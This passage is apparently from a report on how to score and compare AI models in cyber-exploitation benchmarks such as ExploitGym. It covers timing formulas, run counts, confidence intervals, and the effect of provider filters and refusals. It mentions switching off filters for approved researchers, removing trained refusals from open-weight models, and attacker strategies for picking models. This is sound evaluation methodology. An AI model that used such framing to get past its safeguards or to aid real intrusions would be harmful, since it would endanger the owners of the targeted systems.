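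The ratio also has a fault that is reason enough not to rank models by it. Exploiting one more target can make a model's score worse. Suppose a model breaks two of ten targets in ten minutes each, so that *s*/*p* is 10/0.2 = 50 minutes. If it also breaks a third after 100 minutes, the average success takes 40 minutes and *s*/*p* rises to 40/0.3, or about 133 minutes. In general, an extra success makes the score worse if it takes more than about twice the current average. For Mythos Preview that threshold is about 110 minutes, so an additional exploit after 115 minutes would have made its score worse, even though it was well within the time limit.

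### Expected time per success

A better formula charges for failures. Suppose an agent attacks a target, starts afresh after each failure, and succeeds with probability *p* on every attempt. On average it will fail (1 − *p*)/*p* times before it succeeds. At a success rate of 25%, for instance, that is three failures for each success. Each failure costs *f* minutes and the final attempt costs *s*, so the expected time is

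*s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

This equals the total time spent on all runs divided by the number of successes. If failures took the same time as successes, it would reduce to *s*/*p*.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues derive the formula this way in *COCO* (2016) for a platform that compares optimisation programs, but they count the steps a program takes instead of minutes. They trace the formula to a 1997 paper by Kenneth Price and a 2005 analysis by Auger and Hansen.

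On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 spent 62,680 minutes, including failed attempts, to achieve 120 successes, or about 522 minutes per success. Mythos Preview spent 91,686 minutes to achieve 157, or about 584 minutes per success. GPT-5.5 took less time per success, even though it exploited 37 fewer tasks, because its failed attempts were much shorter.

The derivation describes repeated attempts at one target, but each model had only one run at each ExploitGym task. The 522 minutes are therefore the average time GPT-5.5 spent per success across this set of tasks. This average can't be used to predict how long GPT-5.5 would need to exploit a particular target through repeated attempts, because some targets may have a flaw that nobody can exploit, and then no number of attempts would succeed.

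GPT-5.5's lead also depends on a published average that is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the two-hour limit on 24% of tasks and averaged 102.1 minutes across all tasks. Both figures can be true only if its failures that ended before the limit lasted about 109 minutes on average, which is surprisingly long. If the overall average had been 91 minutes, Mythos Preview would have led. The size of the lead also depends on how success is defined. When every captured flag counts, GPT-5.5's lead widens to about 298 minutes per success, against 406 for Mythos Preview.

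### Penalised average time

Solver competitions take a different approach and charge every failure the same amount. The programs in these contests try to solve difficult logic problems before a time limit. *ParamILS* (2014), a framework for tuning such programs, defines the penalised average runtime, or PAR, as the average time per run with each failure counted as a fixed multiple of the limit. With a multiple of *k*, the formula is

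*ps* + (1 − *p*)*kL*

With *k* = 2, an ExploitGym failure counts as 240 minutes, whether it lasted five minutes or the full two hours. Mythos Preview scores 0.175 × 54.7 + 0.825 × 240, or about 208 minutes, and GPT-5.5 scores about 215. Lower is better, so Mythos Preview now ranks ahead of GPT-5.5, reversing the order from expected time per success. The order changes because GPT-5.5's short failures no longer improve its result, while Mythos Preview has 37 more successes.

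The choice of *k* determines how much a slow success is worth. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, show that PAR ranks programs exactly as if each success at time *t* earned 1 − *t*/(*kL*) points and each failure earned none. A success at the time limit therefore earns nothing with *k* = 1, half as much as an immediate success with *k* = 2, and 90% as much with *k* = 10. As *k* grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by success rate alone.

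On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview scores higher than GPT-5.5 for every *k* of 1 or more, but in other comparisons the choice of *k* can change which model scores higher. Suppose again that model A breaks two of ten servers in ten minutes each and model B breaks eight in twenty hours each, with a one-day limit. With *k* = 1, model A earns an average of 0.20 points per server and model B earns 0.13. With *k* = 2, model A still earns 0.20 but model B earns 0.47. In a case like this, a team that picks *k* after seeing the results can choose which model comes out ahead.

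### The area under the success–time curve

A success–time curve starts at zero and steps up each time the model exploits another target. Suppose a model exploits one of ten targets after 30 minutes, with a limit of 120. The curve rises by a tenth at that point and stays there for the remaining 90 minutes, which adds a strip 90 minutes wide and a tenth high. Adding the strips for all the successes gives *p*(*L* − *s*). Dividing by *L* turns this into a share of the largest possible area:

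*p*(1 − *s*/*L*)

Mythos Preview's area is 9.5% and GPT-5.5's is 7.8%. A model that exploited every target instantly would have 100%.

The formula matches the PAR point system with *k* = 1. PAR-1 equals *L* × (1 − area), so the area ranks models exactly as PAR-1 does. Medical statisticians use the same quantity in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur. They plot the share of patients still alive, which corresponds here to the share of targets still unbroken. The area under that curve up to a cut-off date is called the restricted mean survival time, and for a set of targets it is the PAR-1 score.

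The area is also the chance that the model will exploit a randomly chosen target from the set before a patch arrives, assuming the patch is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start and the limit *L*. Under that assumption, an exploit that takes *t* minutes is ready before the patch with probability 1 − *t*/*L*. The two-hour limit is far too short for real patching, but a team could use the same formula with runs and a limit measured in days.

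### How the ranking changes

The table applies each formula to ExploitGym. Lower is better in every column except the area.

| Model | Average success time (minutes) | *s*/*p* (minutes) | Expected time per success (minutes) | PAR-2 (minutes) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.7 | 313 | 584 | 207.6 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 371 | 522 | 214.6 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1 | 850 | 1,721 | 228.6 | 3.5% |
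| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1 | 1,084 | 3,993 | 236.3 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.1 | 3,824 | 5,657 | 237.5 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.1 | 2,835 | 1,847 | 238.3 | 0.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.3 | 14,211 | 26,491 | 239.2 | 0.2% |

Opus 4.6 comes first on average success time, GPT-5.5 on expected time per success, and Mythos Preview on the other three measures. Ranking the seven models by PAR-2 or by area gives the same order as ranking them by number of successes. But speed could have changed the order by area. If Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had swapped average success times, Gemini would have had the larger area despite having three fewer successes.

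PAR-2 also makes very unequal models look similar. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GLM-5.1 four times, but their scores are 208 and 239 minutes because penalties for failed runs make up most of each score. Converting PAR-2 to points avoids this without changing the ranking. On that scale, Mythos Preview has 13.5% of the available points and GLM-5.1 has 0.3%.

### Gaining by giving up

Opus 4.7 succeeded only seven times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its expected time per success is much shorter than theirs and close to that of GPT-5.4, which succeeded 54 times. Opus 4.7 often stopped early, so its failures lasted only 14 minutes on average, against 68 for Opus 4.6, and added little to its total time.

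Much of this advantage comes from how long Opus 4.6 was allowed to run, not from skill at exploitation. In the six-hour experiment, Opus 4.6 found almost all its exploits in the first half hour. If a 30-minute limit had kept all 15 successes from its two-hour runs, at the same average time, its expected time per success would have been at most 1,784 minutes, slightly better than Opus 4.7's 1,847. Stopping Opus 4.6 sooner would then have been enough to close the gap of more than 2,000 minutes between the two models.

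A refusal is an even quicker failure. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. A refusal within seconds hardly changes expected time per success, but PAR penalizes it as much as any other failure.

Quitting can be a sensible choice, because an attacker with thousands of possible targets loses little by abandoning one, and knowing when to move on is a useful skill. Hansen and colleagues make a similar point about optimisation programs. They consider the effect of stopping rules on the score an advantage if stopping matters in practice, but a drawback if it is a trivial detail of the program.

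The formula also gives a rule for when to give up on a target. GPT-5.5 averaged one success per 522 minutes, or about 0.11 successes per hour spent on new targets. Another hour on a target it has not yet exploited is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success in that hour is above 11%. An agent that can estimate this chance well should give up often.

The reply works only while there are plenty of other targets. An attacker who runs Opus 4.7 on all 898 tasks has seven exploits after about 216 hours of running time, and then has no targets left. With Opus 4.6, the attacker has 15 after about 998 hours. If someone wants to break into one particular company, or find out whether one particular flaw is dangerous, the time saved by giving up early doesn't help.

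An attacker with a long list could use both kinds of model, trying a cheap one first and saving the stronger one for whatever remains, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2025) suggest in *HonestCyberEval*. They asked models, now long outdated, to trigger 14 flaws that competition organisers had planted in the web server Nginx. OpenAI's o3-mini solved ten for $8.47 and its o1-preview solved 13 for $105.54. That is $0.85 per success for o3-mini and $8.12 for o1-preview, calculated in the same way as expected time per success but with dollars in place of minutes. A buyer who chose o3-mini on that figure alone would miss at least three flaws that o1-preview could trigger.

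The same calculation for ExploitGym gives $259 per success for GPT-5.5, $423 for GPT-5.4 and $436 for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less per success than Opus 4.6 ($675 versus $1,303), although it is slower per success. Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview.

### A run that quits has not been cut short

The Kaplan–Meier method is a standard way in survival analysis to handle patients who leave a study early. It counts them until they leave and then drops them from the calculation. This works if those who leave have the same prospects as those who stay, which may well be true of a patient who moves to another city. The same condition applies if the method is used for agents that stop early.

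An agent that quits because it sees no way forward has no chance of succeeding afterwards, but the Kaplan–Meier method assumes it has the same chance as the agents still running. Suppose that out of ten runs, two succeed after 10 minutes, six quit after 20, one succeeds after 60, and one is still going at the limit of 120. The true success rate is 30%. The Kaplan–Meier method drops the six runs that quit, which leaves two. When one of those succeeds, the method counts half of the eight runs that hadn't succeeded by 10 minutes as successes by 60, so it estimates a success rate of 60%.

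A run that is still working when it reaches the limit has been cut short, since it might have succeeded later. Every run has the same limit, so this doesn't distort the results up to that point, but the team can't tell what would have happened afterwards. If an outage at the provider interrupts a run, the simplest remedy is to repeat it.

Statisticians use the term competing risks for events that rule each other out, such as quitting and succeeding. The practical solution is to keep every run in the denominator and plot the shares that have succeeded, have quit and are still working over time. In the example, after an hour, 30% of runs have succeeded, 60% have quit and 10% are still working.

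Leaving runs out can distort the result too. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) excluded crashes, refusals and runs that used up their budget while still making progress, to focus on reasoning failures. That is reasonable for that purpose, but in a comparison of speed it would remove the slowest attempts and make a slow model look faster and more successful than it was.

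### Limits, zeros and hard targets

The scores also react differently to the limit, to an absence of successes and to a few very hard targets.

| Score | When the limit rises | With no successes | With a few very hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*/*p* | Late successes can make it worse | Undefined | Slow successes on them can make it worse |
| Expected time per success | Can improve or get worse | Undefined | Long failures can dominate it |
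| PAR-k, with *k* above 1 | Can improve or get worse | *kL* | Each failure adds the same fixed penalty |
| Area | Stays the same or rises | 0 | Each failure adds nothing |

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) points out that under PAR with *k* above 1, a longer time limit can lower the average time. Under PAR-2, a model that needs 130 minutes to exploit a target scores 240 with a 120-minute limit but 130 with a 140-minute limit. Scores computed with different limits therefore aren't comparable.

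The time limit can also change which entrant wins. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 SAT Competition, in which programs look for values that make a logical formula true. The organisers used PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The official winner would have kept first place with any limit above roughly 1,000 seconds. With a shorter limit, the program that finished fourth would usually have won. Changing the penalty multiplier *k* at the 5,000-second limit made no difference to first place. The limit deserves at least as much attention as the penalty, although teams often choose it just to save money.

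Hansen and colleagues warn that expected time per success is likely to be too pessimistic about what happens at or beyond the time limit if the limit exists only for the benchmark and fewer than half the runs succeed. Every model in ExploitGym succeeds in far fewer than half its runs, and Mythos Preview was still finding exploits after two hours.

Expected time per success is undefined for a model with no successes. Four of the seven ExploitGym models had none when the researchers switched the defences on. PAR-2 gives all four a score of 240 minutes, which is clear but doesn't show how they differ. A team can instead report the total time without a success. When a model has only a few successes, one lucky run can greatly change its expected time per success, so the score needs the measures of uncertainty covered in the next section.

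When a test includes hard targets, the average time per success can depend heavily on whether researchers calculate it for each target first or pool the runs first. Suppose a model always breaks an easy target in 10 minutes. On a hard one, it succeeds in 1% of runs, after 60 minutes, and otherwise fails after 120. The expected time per success, including time spent on failed runs, is 10 minutes for the easy target and 11,940 for the hard one, which average to 5,975. Pooling equal numbers of runs on both targets gives 128 minutes instead. Neither figure describes either target well. Hansen and colleagues avoid averaging across different kinds of problem for this reason, though they accept a geometric average, which here would be about 346 minutes.

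The mix of targets affects even a plain success rate. More than half of ExploitGym's tasks involve ordinary programs, where Mythos Preview is strongest. If ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel each counted for a third, its success rate would fall from 17.5% to 15.8%, while GPT-5.5's would barely change, from 13.4% to 13.2%. On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 leads by 22 successes to 12. A team should publish scores for each group of targets as well as the total. It could also weight tasks by difficulty, as the hacking benchmark Cybench does using the time people took to solve them, but few known flaws have recorded solve times.

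### Comparing speed on targets that every model solves

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare times only on targets that all the models exploit, so that nobody has to decide how many minutes to count for a failure.

Lovelace and colleagues compared two systems on the Metasploitable 2 server: an older one, in which a person typed in the commands that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposed, and a newer one, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked alone. They ran each with and without an added memory of earlier findings. All the combinations broke into the server, so the researchers could compare their efficiency directly. In the older system, the added memory raised the average thinking time per cycle from 99 to 287 seconds, while the average number of cycles stayed at 2.4. This is good evidence that the memory slowed the system without helping it on this server.

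The newer system made three planning decisions in every run, but its times ranged from 2.2 to 11.5 minutes without the memory and from 3.6 to 19 minutes with it. Lovelace and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about speed, because they had only three runs of one kind and two of the other. On two harder machines, the older system stalled before completing the attack, so this method could not compare the systems where they differed most.

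In a larger benchmark, the method can correct a misleading average. GPT-5.5's successes in ExploitGym took an average of 49.6 minutes and Mythos Preview's took 54.7, but the two models didn't solve the same tasks. Both solved 91, Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Suppose Mythos Preview took 40 minutes on each shared task and 75 on each of its other 66, while GPT-5.5 took 45 on each shared task and 64 on each of its other 29. These invented times reproduce the published averages, yet Mythos Preview is faster on every task that both models solved. Checking whether something like this happened would require the times for individual tasks.

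The shared set shrinks quickly as models join the comparison. GLM-5.1 solved only four targets, so all seven models can have at most four in common, and those are probably among the easiest. It is therefore better to compare speed between pairs of models and to give the number of shared targets each time. The comparison also does not measure how many targets a model can solve, so solving a hundred targets outside the shared set would not improve a model's result.

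### What to report

The success–time curve should come first, with every run in the denominator, because readers can pick a deadline and read off the share of targets exploited, or pick a share and read off the time. The curve should show single runs, not the fastest of three trials as in Anthropic's chart of the Firefox crash tests. A model with a 30% chance of success by a given time in one trial has a 66% chance of at least one success by that time in three independent trials.

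Graham and colleagues explain that if one model's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first model wins under any score that depends only on when successes arrive and never values a later one more highly. Such scores include PAR and the area under the curve, but not expected time per success, which also depends on how long the failures lasted, and the curve doesn't show that. This kind of dominance can be rare. The winner of the 2023 SAT Competition dominated only two of the other programs.

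A report should accompany the curve with the number of successes, the average time of a success, the average time of a failure, and the reasons runs ended. Readers can calculate every score in this section from those figures and the limit.

A team should add a combined score only after that, and should choose the formula, time limit and any penalty for a stated purpose before the first run. For a company that always installs patches within twelve hours, the right score is the share of targets exploited within twelve hours. If the patch is equally likely to arrive at any time up to the limit, the area under the curve fits. If the chance of a patch is the same in every hour that the flaw stays open, the team should use the exponential score, which Graham and colleagues also test and which counts each success for a little less with every hour that passes. Expected time per success suits someone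 who pays for machine time and has many interchangeable targets, such as a defender sorting thousands of old bug reports.

A published result for ExploitGym could then read: "Within two hours, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Mythos Preview scored 9.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 7.8% on the area score, which was chosen in advance to reflect a race against patches. GPT-5.5 took less time per success (522 minutes, compared with 584 for Mythos Preview), mainly because its failed runs were shorter."

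## How many runs are needed and how certain a ranking is

The figures in that example would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. Erdem's 100 runs per model on one server show how large the differences can be. A run was a full success if the agent exploited all three of the server's weak services.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% |
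| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which Erdem also uses. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With 100 runs, the interval reaches about ten points either way when the rate is near 50%, and less when it is near 0% or 100%. Gemini is clearly first and Qwen clearly last, but even 100 runs can't put the other two in order. (Claude's figure is probably too low, because an overloaded service cut short 39 of its runs.)

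If two models' true success rates were 61% and 56%, a team would need about 1,500 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 35 runs of each would be enough if the rates were 85% and 56%.

Earlier studies used far fewer runs. The papers that Happe and Cito reviewed report between one and ten, with a median of five. Happe and Cito recommend at least five, based on what other researchers did rather than on a calculation of precision. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%. If two models with true rates of 85% and 56% had five runs each, the weaker one would tie with or beat the stronger about a quarter of the time.

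Even ten runs per target give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate on that target. In Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), ten models attempted ten security challenges ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one hard challenge in one of its ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 2% to 40%. A model that never solved a challenge may still be able to, since a model with a 20% chance of success per run fails all ten runs about 11% of the time.

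Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target. That gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, enough to detect a difference as large as that between 50% and 19%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly finds that telling apart the coding agents it compared would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each on a single task.

### More runs or more CVEs

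Erdem's 100 runs measure success on one server fairly precisely, but they can't show how the models would do on another server. A comparison across many CVEs is uncertain both because the same model gets different results from run to run and because a different set of CVEs would have given a different score.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Variation between runs makes estimates of both uncertain, while variation between questions adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalized accuracy.

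Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. If a model has *K* runs on each of *n* CVEs, the variance of its average score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *V* measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one CVE to another, and *W* measures how much its results differ between runs on the same CVE. More runs per CVE shrink only the second term, while more CVEs shrink both.

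The table applies the formula to one of Miller's examples, in which the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. It shows 95% margins in percentage points.

| CVEs | Runs per CVE | Total runs | Margin for these exact CVEs | Margin for similar CVEs in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±15 | ±18 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | ±8 | ±13 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | ±5 | ±11 |
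| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | ±10 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | ±8 | ±10 |

For a claim about CVEs in general, one run on each of 90 CVEs is as precise as unlimited runs on each of 30. But adding runs often takes less work than adding CVEs. Each CVE-Bench flaw took 5 to 24 person-hours to reproduce, so another 60 would take 300 to 1,440. Three to five runs on each CVE is a reasonable compromise, and a small trial can show whether *W*/*K* is still large enough to justify more runs.

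The formula assumes that the CVEs are a random sample from the population of interest. Exploitation benchmarks rarely use random samples, because researchers keep the CVEs they can reproduce. The margins of error don't include any error from that selection, and more runs, or more CVEs chosen the same way, wouldn't remove it.

Studies of other kinds of agent show how much scores change between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a software repair benchmark and found that an agent's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, eight agents attempted every task three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across the three rounds, but only agents close together in the ranking changed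 places. This suggests that on a benchmark with many tasks, chance differences between runs mainly affect the order of closely ranked agents. All three rounds used the same tasks, so they can't show how the ranking would change with different tasks.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, may not remove the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because doing so can alter the model's behaviour and turn variation between runs into variation between targets. For example, a model that solved one target 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might now always solve the first and never the second. The runs would agree, but the score would depend more heavily on which targets the researchers had picked.

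### Best of three

Luo and colleagues at Fudan count a server as broken if at least one of three runs succeeds. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic do the same for each Firefox and Windows flaw. *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce 30 CVEs, also reports the best of three runs.

A model with a 30% chance of success in one run has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs, because all three fail only about 34% of the time (0.7³). A best-of-three score is therefore not comparable to single-run scores such as ExploitGym's. Best-of-three scoring also widens some gaps between models and narrows others. Single-run rates of 10% and 30% become 27% and 66%, while rates of 80% and 90% both become more than 99%.

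Readers can't convert between a single-run rate and a best-of-three score from the average alone. A model that always exploits three targets in ten and never exploits the rest scores 30% on both measures. A model with a 30% chance of exploiting each target in any run has the same single-run rate but a best-of-three score of about 66%.

Best-of-three is a sensible measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it lets one lucky run decide a result. Two models in the Fudan study, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3-235B, did slightly better on servers with three secure services than on servers with one. In every case where these models succeeded only on the servers with more services, just one of the three runs had worked, so Luo and colleagues concluded that the reversal was probably chance.

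Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting how often all *k* runs succeed. The model with a 30% chance on every target would succeed in all of three runs 2.7% of the time. Comparing the two figures shows how much of a score depends on having several tries.

### Fastest of three

The more a model's times vary, the more the fastest of several runs understates its typical time. Suppose a model always succeeds, and its time is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100 minutes. On average, a single run takes 60 minutes, the fastest of three takes 40, and the fastest of 50 takes less than 22.

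The method also makes reliable models look faster than unreliable ones. Suppose a second model has the same range of times when it succeeds, but succeeds in only a third of its runs. On the targets it breaks, it usually succeeds just once, so its fastest time averages about 55 minutes. The first model appears 15 minutes faster, although the two models' successful runs take equally long.

In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Claude Mythos Preview crashed 13 of the 18 targets within 40 minutes, about half the time Claude Opus 4.8 needed for 11. Each time is the fastest of three runs, so part of the gap may reflect Mythos Preview's greater reliability, which gave it more chances at a fast time. Publishing the time of every run would help separate speed from reliability.

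### Anthropic's 50-run test

Xiao and colleagues measured reliability by giving their three strongest models 50 runs on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, or 2,700 runs in all. In each run, the model had to turn the flaw's patch into a proof-of-concept crash, not a working exploit.

| Model | Flaws crashed in at least one of 3 runs | Flaws crashed in all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 7 |
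| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 1 |

The two models look fairly close on the best-of-three count, but their reliability differs much more in the 50-run test. Claude Opus 4.6, the third model, also succeeded in every run on only one flaw.

Fifty successes in 50 runs support a true success rate of at least 93%, while three in three support a rate of at least about 44%. But counting only perfect records is strict, since a model with a 98% chance of success per run would fail at least once in 50 runs about 64% of the time. Counting the flaws a model crashed in at least 90% of runs would be less sensitive to a single failure. Xiao and colleagues also plot each model's success rates from its own easiest flaw to its hardest, so their chart doesn't show whether the same flaws were easy for different models.

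### Why 150 servers can count as 36

The Fudan group's 150 servers with one secure service contain only 30 CVEs, with five servers for each. MiniMax M2.1 broke into 27.3% of these servers, and Luo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 20.8% to 35.0%. Wilson's formula gives the same interval when all 150 servers are treated as independent.

The servers are not independent. The missing Metasploit exploit for one Apache OFBiz flaw, for example, is likely to make an agent fail on all five of that flaw's servers. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster has *m* servers and the results within it have a correlation of *r*, the number of servers should be divided by

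1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With five servers per CVE and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 150 servers then provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 4.2, about 2.05, which raises it from seven points to about fifteen.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, because Luo and colleagues don't report the actual value. At 0.5, the servers would provide as much information as 50 independent ones, and at 1, as much as 30. Anyone with the results for each server could calculate the correlation for each model.

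Ignoring clusters can make results look much more certain than they are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that treating questions about the same passage as a cluster tripled the standard error, which is about half of a 95% margin. Repeated runs on the same server also form a cluster, so three runs on each of 150 servers do not give 450 independent results.

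### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models' separate intervals are a poor guide to whether one is better, because both models faced the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing them task by task removes much of the variation they share. The two leaders in ExploitGym had the following results.

| | GPT-5.5 solved it | GPT-5.5 did not |
|---|---|---|
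| Mythos Preview solved it | 91 | 66 |
| Mythos Preview did not | 29 | 712 |

(Wang and colleagues give 56 and 26 instead of 66 and 29, because they leave out tasks that a weaker model also solved.)

Both models solved 91 of the tasks and neither solved 712, and these tasks don't show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 95, which one model solved and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each of these 95 tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 66 to 29 would be about 0.0002.

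In the same data, Mythos Preview solved 4.1 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 6.2. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to 0.8 to 7.5. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, although the 520 tasks from ordinary programs come from only 161 software projects. Accounting for this grouping would have to nearly double the standard error before the first interval included zero. Mythos Preview's lead under these test conditions is therefore unlikely to be luck.

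GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on Linux kernel tasks, 22 successes to 12, is harder to judge because the number of tasks both models solved is unknown. If GPT-5.5 solved all 12 of the tasks that Mythos Preview did, the tasks solved by only one model split 10 to 0, and the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 0.002. If the models had no successes in common, the split is 22 to 12, and the probability is about 0.12. Publishing the result for every task would show how many they both solved.

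A single run per task also can't show which tasks a model solves reliably, because repeated runs often give different results. On Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks, 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others. The leaders' different successes may reflect different strategies or patterns of reasoning, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but two sets of runs by the same model would also differ. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 240 tasks and no chance on the rest, it would solve about 120 tasks in each set, with about 60 solved in both, 60 only in the first and 60 only in the second. To find out whether GPT-5.5 can do something that Mythos Preview can't, researchers would need to run each model several times on the 95 tasks where their results differed.

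Repeated runs also make the comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 programming problems from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

Testing many pairs of models raises the chance of a false alarm. Seven models make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, tests at the usual 5% level would find about one "significant" difference on average. Erdem therefore applies a correction that raises the standard of evidence as the number of tests grows. Qwen listed the server's confidential files in 79% of runs and Claude in 61%. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 0.009 for that test alone, but 0.052 after correction for 37 tests, so Erdem does not count it as significant.

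### Intervals for a combined score

Simple formulas work for success rates, but not for scores that combine success with time, such as the area under the success–time curve. For these, a team can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results it already has. For 30 CVEs, the procedure is:

1. Draw 30 CVEs at random from the 30, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model.
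2. For each CVE drawn, take each model's runs on it and draw the same number of runs from them, again allowing repeats. Keep each run's result and time together.
3. Calculate every model's score and rank the models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.

Each of the 10,000 rounds should resample whole CVEs, to keep related servers together, and use the same draw for every model, so that models are compared on the same CVEs. The middle 95% of a model's 10,000 scores is its interval. The team should also calculate the difference between each pair of models in every round to get an interval for one model's lead over the other.

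*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also draws whole questions, because its reworded versions of a question are not independent. For plain success rates, the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the paired and clustered calculations.

The second step makes the intervals somewhat too wide when there are only a few runs per CVE, because the differences between CVEs already include some of the random variation between runs. A team that wants narrower intervals can leave that step out. A team that cares only about these 30 CVEs should instead skip the first step and redraw only the runs. This requires many more than three runs per CVE. If a model fails all three runs on a CVE, every redraw will also be three failures, which amounts to assuming that the model always fails on that CVE.

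The team should also report how often each model ranks first. Suppose model A comes first in 71% of the rounds, model B in 27% and model C in 2%. Model A is the best guess for first place, but a different sample of CVEs and runs could easily have put model B ahead. A published table should then list A and B as too close to rank, even if A's score is higher.

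## Comparing closed and open-weight models fairly

Even a ranking based on thousands of runs can be unfair if the models ran under different conditions. The risk is greatest when a comparison includes both closed and open-weight models. A closed model comes with its provider's filters, hardware and update schedule, while an open-weight model may run on the researchers' own machines or those of any company that hosts it. These differences can affect how often a model succeeds and how long it takes.

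### What the model can do and what its provider allows

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that switches off OpenAI's filters for approved security researchers, and it solved 120 tasks. When they turned the default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had made a tool call. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and never got past initial exploration.

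Both results are correct. The 120 successes measure the model's capability, which indicates how dangerous it would be if it were stolen. The result of zero successes is for the product as deployed, so it is relevant to what a customer without approval could do. It covers only the default prompt, however, and is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop a determined attacker.

A product can score far below the capability of its underlying model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and route them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the system card for the two products, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 on these tasks would therefore measure Opus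 4.8 rather than the model underlying Fable 5.

Researchers may also remove the filters from only some of the models they compare. Wang and colleagues name approved-access programmes only for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether filters affected Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM-5.1. An open-weight model has no provider filters when researchers run it on their own hardware, but it may have some when they rent it from a host. Wang and colleagues used GLM-5.1, which is open-weight, through its maker's official service.

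Approved access removes only the filters. A model may still refuse because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did on 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 on 23. These refusals had little effect on the ranking. If both models had solved every task they refused, GLM-5.1 would have had 27 successes instead of 4, and GPT-5.4 would have had 90 instead of 54, still well short of GPT-5.5.

Trained refusals also reduce risk less in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Every customer of a closed model gets it with the refusals in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it to remove them.

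### Two results and six outcomes

A comparison should report two results for each model, one for its capability and one for the product as deployed. Both require recording why each run ended.

| Outcome | In the capability result | In the product result |
|---|---|---|
| The checker confirms a success | Success | Success |
| The agent tries and fails | Failure | Failure |
| The model refuses | Refusal, listed separately | Refusal, listed separately |
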